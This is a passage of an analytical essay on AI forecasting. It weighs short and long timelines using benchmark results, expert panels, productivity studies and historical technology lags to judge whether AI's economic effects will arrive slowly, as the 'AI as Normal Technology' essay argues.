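| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
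| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

(The last figure comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter.) In July the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised older material. In September the standard harness let a model carry forward notes it chose to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

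Constantin (2026) correctly attributes the last 37 points of GPT-6 Astra's score to the setup, but the paper's title, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because the model got the other 62.7 without it. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built to beat the test but accepts general settings available to every paying customer. The higher figures are probably the relevant ones for forecasting what AI can do in practice, since customers use the settings too. The standard harness is better for comparing models.

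On either measure, AI went from scoring almost nothing to completing most of the test in eight months. GPT-6 Astra even needed 51.7% fewer moves than people did on average, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. But the worlds are small and closed, and ARC Prize itself said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading tests often reach their ceiling within two years of release, partly because developers target the tests and questions leak into training data. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast AI can acquire a skill once people measure it, but the freelance projects are better evidence of how well AI can do work.

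### The panel that said 2050

Some forecasts, however, are much longer. The most careful come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The Institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting political events.

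In April and May 2026 the Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the important tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by the end of 2039 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065.

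All these dates assume that it happens this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes one half around 2057. That year is a rough estimate because it combines medians from separate answers, but the panel's actual forecast is somewhat later than the headline date.

The milestone is also very demanding because it covers every occupation, so a single one can delay the date by decades even if AI has long since overtaken professionals in all the others. And the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* notes that researchers often use third-person questions like this to get more honest answers. But here the wording adds the time that experts need to be convinced. A person could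 believe that AI will do most office work better than people by 2035 and still answer 2050.

The Institute published the panellists' dates but left their reasons to a separate analysis, so its summary does not show whether any panellist had steam or electricity in mind. They may not have shared the same reasons anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers an earlier round in which people with similar forecasts disagreed deeply about the reasons for them.

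The panel did compare AI with earlier technologies in another question, which asked about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a scale on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade", electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture is a "technology of the millennium". On average, the experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to AI having an impact on the level of electricity.

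Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, show the same division more clearly. They asked economists and other groups about AI's capabilities in 2030 and, separately, about the economy. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, which meets the objection about reliability. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to "moderate" or "rapid" progress. Even in the moderate scenario, AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days. Yet most of the economists expected growth close to past trends, partly because of adoption lags and the record of general-purpose technologies. The economists used history to predict the effects of capable AI, but they still expected capable AI soon.

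### Forecasts of a few years

Murphy and colleagues report that the leaders of the big AI companies have predicted human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029. These leaders have money at stake, but other forecasters get similar dates from measured trends. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, moved his median estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had improved its measurements and tested new models. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier again.

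Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because the first date is for one occupation and the second is for all of them. The rest comes from the evidence used. Short forecasts extend trends in AI itself, such as time horizons and the growth of computing power, and also assume that AI will speed up AI research. Trends can break, and the one in time horizons covers only a few years and mostly software tasks. Redwood Research's author had thought it possible that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 50% reliability by the middle of 2025, but it did not.

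Still, the short forecasts have the better record so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd sits on the panel and includes his own misses. The superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, the experts underestimated it less, and the company leaders slightly overestimated it.

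The panel greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. AI reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the forecast for such a result was about 2054.

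The same may be happening with reliability. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected 2028. If the horizon grew from Mythos's 3 hours and 6 minutes at the doubling times of 2024 and 2025, it would reach eight hours between November 2026 and January 2027. That is only an extrapolation, but in October Todd thought the horizon was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year.

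These misses don't prove that 2050 is wrong, since errors about test scores a year or two ahead are weak evidence of when AI will master the last and hardest occupation. Another reason for doubt is that studies of old predictions found that people tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though Sarma and colleagues caution that the data were limited. The panel's dates of 2050 and 2047 fit this pattern, at 24 and 21 years away. Forecasters on the website Metaculus have broken it, since their median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though their definition is easier to meet.

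People who underestimated AI's capabilities have predicted its effects much more accurately. Todd and most of the other forecasters expected no large change in national income or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

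## Whether AI's effects will come as slowly as those of earlier technologies

Forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on national income or employment by 2026 have been right so far. This may be because, four years after ChatGPT's release, it is too early for even a transformative technology to show up in national statistics. Or AI's effects may depend on things that better AI can't speed up, in which case they will take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the second view and have made the fullest case for it.

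### Four speed limits

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, classes AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. "Normal" therefore doesn't mean unimportant, and the essay predicts that AI will eventually redefine most jobs.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages: someone invents a method, someone else builds products with it, people begin to use the products, and finally firms, laws and habits adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't shorten the others. The table adapts slides from Narayanan's World Bank talk of the same title.

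| Stage | Example | Measured by | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials with professional users | Unreliable results; the work of turning a model into a product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation; laws and norms |

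The product stage is longer than it looks. Social media feeds run on very general machine learning models, but engineers may still have to write something like a million lines of other code around them. Early users then have to find out where a product helps and where it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. (The latest survey figure, 6.3%, is already above the top of that range.)

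Adaptation depends on people who may have little reason to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electrified factory, which paid off only after owners redesigned the building and the jobs in it. They also mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

Progress in each stage also depends on progress in the others. Developers improve a product by seeing how people use it, and people use it more as it improves. This loop took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet.

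On this argument, the speed of AI research hardly matters. In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to critics in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that even AI systems that improved themselves would run into limits outside the technology. They found it strange that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. In 2026 Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that he still expected the effects to take "decades, not months or years".

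They attach no probabilities to the forecast and don't say how large an effect must be to count, so "decades" is hard to test.

### Where mistakes are dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that AI is adopted slowly comes from decisions that can seriously harm people. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals based on predictions, such as who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of mistreatment. Most of the systems used simple statistical formulas that were decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind modern language models.

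They also explain why the hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed so many cases and gave doctors so many false alerts. Epic, which makes medical records software, had trained the tool on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly predicting what doctors had already worked out. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

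This is good evidence that a builder can learn very late whether a medical tool works, but poor evidence that hospitals adopt such tools slowly. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the Epic sepsis model since 2017, although the Food and Drug Administration had not reviewed it and nobody was monitoring its results across sites. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that more than half of American hospitals use it.

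Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the 2010 flash crash has the same problem. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash, and they cite it to show that regulators can impose new limits. But traders had adopted the technology long before the crash, and the limits came afterwards. Safety concerns slow adoption only when somebody checks a product before it goes into use.

They would probably reply that people mostly use medical AI for harmless jobs. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The harmless jobs are spreading quickly. *The deployment has already happened* (iccn, 2026), a newsletter for clinicians, cites Becker's Hospital Review figures showing that the Kaiser Permanente health system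 has put AI scribes, which write up consultations, into 40 hospitals.

Self-driving cars fit the argument much better, because a crash can kill and developers could expand their tests on real roads only gradually, over more than two decades. The less careful companies didn't succeed sooner. Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But caution can also lead to deaths. Semafor cites a 2017 study in which RAND estimated that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, compared with waiting for nearly perfect ones.

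Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate what share of the economy resembles driving. Most office work doesn't, because a bad first draft of a report injures nobody and a colleague can correct it. We can therefore infer little from slow uptake in dangerous work about how quickly AI will change other work.

### The equipment is already there

Electricity had to wait for power stations and new factories, whereas ChatGPT ran on equipment that offices already had. Critics conclude that AI can skip the slowest part of the process.

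Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they still have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment has made diffusion only slightly faster. They suggest it feels much faster because people now have to keep deciding whether to use AI, whereas in the 1990s the price of a computer let people put off that kind of decision for years.

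Their own figures are inconclusive. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they note that it had apparently reached only 200 million a year later, so growth slowed sharply. Fink and colleagues' estimate of roughly 500 million users a month by the middle of 2023 doesn't fit that slowdown, and the counts probably measure different things.

Another of their examples arguably helps the critics. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. When GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, use rose dramatically. The rise came from a product change that immediately removed the need to pick a better model from a menu, rather than from users slowly learning to value those models.

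Measured by number of users, generative AI reached nearly half of American workers about twice as fast as the computer did, so "slightly" faster understates the difference. This holds even with the less generous of the two reasonable starting dates. Nobody has a comparable series for hours of use, which is the measure Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

### More code, a little more software

Programming is a good place to look for AI's effects because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using an AI tool with similar developers who had not, both before and after the first group started.

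Demirer and colleagues counted commits, the batches of changes that developers save as they work. They found that tools that complete code as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

Far less of this extra output reached users. Developers with AI produced 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches. Quartz (2026) gives different figures for the latest tools, 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, but the gap is just as wide. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

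They attribute the shrinkage to the steps that people still do, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. At an elasticity of zero, the two would be like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are useless without extra wheels. Higher values mean that one can replace the other more easily, but 0.25 is low enough that neither can easily replace the other.

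A standard formula gives a feel for the number. Let *C* be coding activity and *H* the human work on everything else, each set to 1 before AI:

releases = [*s* × *C*⁻³ + (1 − *s*) × *H*⁻³]^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If *C* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1, the weight *s* must be about 0.57 for releases to rise to the observed 1.3. If coding then became free and unlimited, the first term would vanish and releases would rise to only 1.33. By this estimate, programmers already have nearly all the benefit they can get from faster coding alone.

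The result reverses if AI also helps with the rest of the job. If *H* doubles because AI reviews, tests and plans as well, the same formula gives 2.3 times as many releases as before. The formula simplifies by treating coding as the only work AI does, so the exact figures mean little. Demirer and colleagues measured a bottleneck that exists now, and their result doesn't show whether it will last.

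Other estimates for programmers are lower still. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports a 3.6% productivity gain by the end of 2024, all of it among experienced programmers, although beginners used AI for more of their code.

For the whole economy, the best available starting point is the American survey in which workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours by mid-2026. If they turned all of that time into extra output, AI added about 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026 (2.2 / 3.5 years). By Crafts's figures, information technology added 0.68 points a year in 1974–90, the years of Solow's joke. If only a sixth of the saved time became extra output, roughly the ratio of extra releases to extra commits, AI added 0.1 points a year, too little to detect in national accounts.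 Both AI estimates rely on workers' own reports of time saved, so they give only a rough range.

### Can AI do the rest of the job?

The second objection to a delay of decades is that AI can do some of the work needed to put it to use. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent can connect itself to a company's old software, write instructions for staff and check another agent's work. In Sumner's rewrite of Bun, copies of Claude reviewed code that other copies had written, the kind of step that holds up releases elsewhere.

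theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, takes this further. On this blogger's view the whole debate comes down to whether AI can go on acquiring abilities until it covers everything that people can do, including managing other AIs. The blogger even proposes a general method, which is to pay people to let you record them at work and train the next model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the argument about recordings that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten and differs from one organisation to the next, so AI may have to learn it separately in each, and firms may refuse to share the data. They also argue that AI tends to speed up parts of the work that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints hold up the slow parts. Some gains cancel out, as when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more paperwork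 and neither ends up better off.

Radiology is the best example for the view that AI's effects will come slowly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show projections that employment in the field will grow for decades. He doesn't attribute this growth to any skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests instead that a job may be more than the list of its tasks. Another possibility is that the list leaves out some tasks, such as taking responsibility for a diagnosis.

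In a footnote to their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to a commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. AI agents now complete about two-fifths of the freelance projects in one test to a professional standard. These agents are much closer to such an assistant than anything that existed in April 2025, but the projects come with full instructions and don't require anyone to trust the agent with their bank account.

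### Firms with nothing to reorganise

The founders of a company started in 2026 can design every job around AI from the first day because they have no existing operations to convert. If such companies grow quickly, slow adaptation by older companies will do little to delay AI's effects.

Computing offers a test. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, found in American payroll data that firms which first hired staff in 1978 or later employed 2.6 million people in 1978 and 45.7 million, or 42% of the total, by 1998. Employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million. The newer firms lasted reasonably well, with each year's entrants still having about 80% of their initial payroll after five years.

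So new firms can take over a large part of an economy, but these took two decades to reach two-fifths. Much of that would surely have happened without computers, because new firms are always replacing old ones. To estimate how much was due to computing, Esposito and Zhang compared industries that were more and less exposed to automation. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, older firms had lost an extra 5 points of employment by 1982, a fairly precise estimate. New firms had gained an extra 6 points by 1998, but the standard error was 7, so the true figure could easily be zero.

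AI seems to be encouraging people to start companies. Recent studies that Esposito and Zhang cite find 10 to 20% more new firms in industries where AI can help with founding a business. In 1998, firms founded after 1977 had 45.7 million jobs, or 42% of all jobs. If there had been 20% more of these firms, equally large and lasting, their share would have risen only to about 47%. For AI to change the economy mainly through new firms in less than ten years, those firms would have to grow far faster than the ones founded after 1977.

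Esposito and Zhang found that, through the first quarter of 2026, payroll jobs at new and existing firms grew no differently in industries more exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. Their model predicts this result when a technology spreads gradually. In the model, a sudden gain from AI cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, while the same gain spread over seven years produces a dip of 0.25%. They acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on jobs.

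### Withheld models and boiler rules

AI's makers have also begun to slow its spread, because capable models can be misused. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* describes how Anthropic published a 245-page account of its Mythos model but judged the model too dangerous for public release. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had paused general release of its new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. These filters are meant to stop people from using a model for things like breaking into computers.

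The long forecast depends on insecurity holding AI back, and in this case it does. The pause may seem similar to the boiler safety laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list the steamboat industry among those where regulation ended a race to cut corners on safety.

The history of boilers doesn't support the comparison, however, because danger hardly slowed the spread of steam power. Boiler explosions in Britain killed the most people in the 1850s and 1860s, when steam also did the most for productivity, and American river traffic kept growing while steamboats were blowing up. Owners bought dangerous boilers because they were profitable, and makers had no control over boilers once they were installed. Safety rules came decades later and made engines safer without making them scarce.

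Anthropic runs its models on computers that it controls, so it can withhold a model or limit who uses it in a way that no boilermaker could. It is also acting voluntarily, before the harm occurs. A closer parallel is James Watt's opposition to high-pressure steam, which engineers ignored soon after his patent expired. Anthropic has no patent on frontier AI, and OpenAI, Google and others can release models while it waits. A single company's pause therefore does little to slow the technology unless its competitors or a government join in.

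The delays have also been short by the standards of earlier technologies. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and on 9 November it offered the public Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with a newer version of Mythos but has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The November pause has a condition instead of an end date, so it could last longer, especially as people will keep looking for ways round the safeguards.

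Even a pause of a year or two would have little effect on most workplaces, which make little use of the models they already have. It would matter more in fields where the newest model can do things the previous one couldn't. Mythos is the obvious example, and it also shows that withholding a model doesn't contain its effects. Only a small group of partners was using it, but programmers everywhere soon had thousands of newly discovered flaws to fix.

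### What the choice of case does to the date

Forecasters who expect slow effects from AI usually add a past technology's lag to a start date for AI. Steam's effect on productivity peaked about a century after Watt's patent. Electricity's productivity surge came about four decades after the first power stations, and computing's came about 25 years after the microprocessor. The table adds each of these lags to 2012, the year of AlexNet, and to 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

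| Model for AI | Lag in years | Counted from 2012 | Counted from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 100 | 2112 | 2122 |
| Electricity | 40 | 2052 | 2062 |
| Computing | 25 | 2037 | 2047 |

Changing the starting point shifts the estimated date by ten years, and choosing a different historical case shifts it by up to 75. The earliest date, 2037, is 25 years after the 2012 starting point, so a person who says that history shows AI will take decades could mean any date from then, when many of today's workers will still be employed, to 2122, when none of them will be alive.

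The rows are not quite comparable, because steam's century-long lag is measured to its peak and the other two lags are measured to the start of a surge. Steam's strongest period began 81 years after Watt's patent, and using that lag instead would make the dates in its row earlier, 2093 and 2103.

A better estimate matches the stages that Esposito and Zhang define, instead of adding every lag to the same year. Computing's surge began in 1995, 24 years after the microprocessor, 18 years after the first mass-market machines and 14 years after the IBM PC. Adding these lags to the dates of the AI counterparts, AlexNet (2012), GPT-2 (2019) and ChatGPT (2022), gives 2036, 2037 and 2036 for the start of AI's surge.

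The three sums agree because of a single coincidence. AI reached each of these milestones 41 or 42 years after computing did, so each sum amounts to adding about 41 years to 1995. A fourth sum, based on the origins of the two fields, fails. Computing took 51 years from its first programs to its surge, so AI's surge should have come 51 years after the Dartmouth workshop, in 2007. The same method applied to electricity gives 2049 from its first power stations and 2042 from the Niagara line.

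### A regression that puts poor countries ahead

A forecaster who dislikes choosing among cases could use a trend fitted to many technologies at once, such as the line that Fink and colleagues fitted to their adoption lags:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

For a technology invented in 2012, this gives 4.350 − 0.0111 × 192 = 2.22, and e^2.22 is a lag of about 9 years. The line fitted to technologies invented after 1990 gives about 3 years. So the average country should have had AI by 2021 according to the first line, and by 2015 according to the second.

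The paper also fits separate lines for rich and poor countries, but the result is implausible. The lag for a 2012 invention comes out at 10.7 years in advanced economies and 9.0 in developing ones, which implies that developing countries get new technology first. In the data, advanced economies consistently adopt first. Lags in developing countries were much longer to begin with but have fallen faster, so the two straight lines cross, at inventions from about 1980.

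The post-1990 trend lines do put advanced economies ahead, at 2 years against 3, but the advanced-economy line rests on 12 observations of mobile networks. Such lines extrapolate poorly. Extended back to 1876, the post-1990 line for the whole world implies that the average country should have waited over 6,000 years for the telephone.

Even a perfect regression of this kind would date only AI's arrival in a country, and not its effects there.

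### Three cases

The reference class for this forecast, meaning the set of past cases behind it, has three members, with lags of 25, 40 and 100 years. If AI's lag comes from the same distribution, each of the four lags is equally likely to be the shortest or the longest. There is then a one in four chance that AI's surge comes in under 25 years, a one in four chance that it takes more than a century, and an even chance of something in between. This forecast is very broad, and the three cases alone can't support a more precise one.

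By these numbers, each technology was quicker than the last. This may be a trend, but three unrelated numbers would fall in descending order one time in six, and computing was slower than electricity if one counts from the first computers on sale. The cases also overlap, because computers run on electricity and AI runs on computers. Some of AI's gains may therefore be delayed gains from computing.

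The earlier technologies used for comparison are also all successes. Economists study steam, electricity and computing because they transformed the economy, and a promising invention that never did so has no lag to record. These cases can suggest how long AI would take to transform the economy if it does, but not whether it will.

The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison for AI, but he would give equal weight to the boom after the Second World War, which did not come from radical new technologies, and to the early end of the information technology boom. Adding these cases would make the forecast vaguer, which is probably an improvement. Productivity can surge without a new general-purpose technology, so a surge in the 2030s wouldn't prove that AI caused it.

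A deeper objection is that AI may not belong in the same class as earlier technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of moving from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI belongs with past technologies, though a technology unlike any other could also start slowly. She still thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

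The reasons for past delays are more useful to forecasters than their length. Mill owners waited for steam power to become cheap, but anyone can already try AI for free. Factory owners waited for buildings to wear out. Nothing exactly like that holds back AI, though a hospital's procedures or a bank's old software can be just as hard to replace. Demirer and colleagues have measured one cause of delay that does apply now, the human work between writing code and releasing it. If AI takes over that work, past delays will no longer be a good guide for software, though they may still be useful for hospitals.

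Until then, a planner doesn't have to choose one row of the table. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts as military planners treat possible wars, by asking whether a scenario is plausible and would find people unprepared. A surge in 2036 passes that test as easily as one in 2062. A school deciding what to teach five-year-olds has to consider both dates, because those children will be 15 in 2036 and 41 in 2062.
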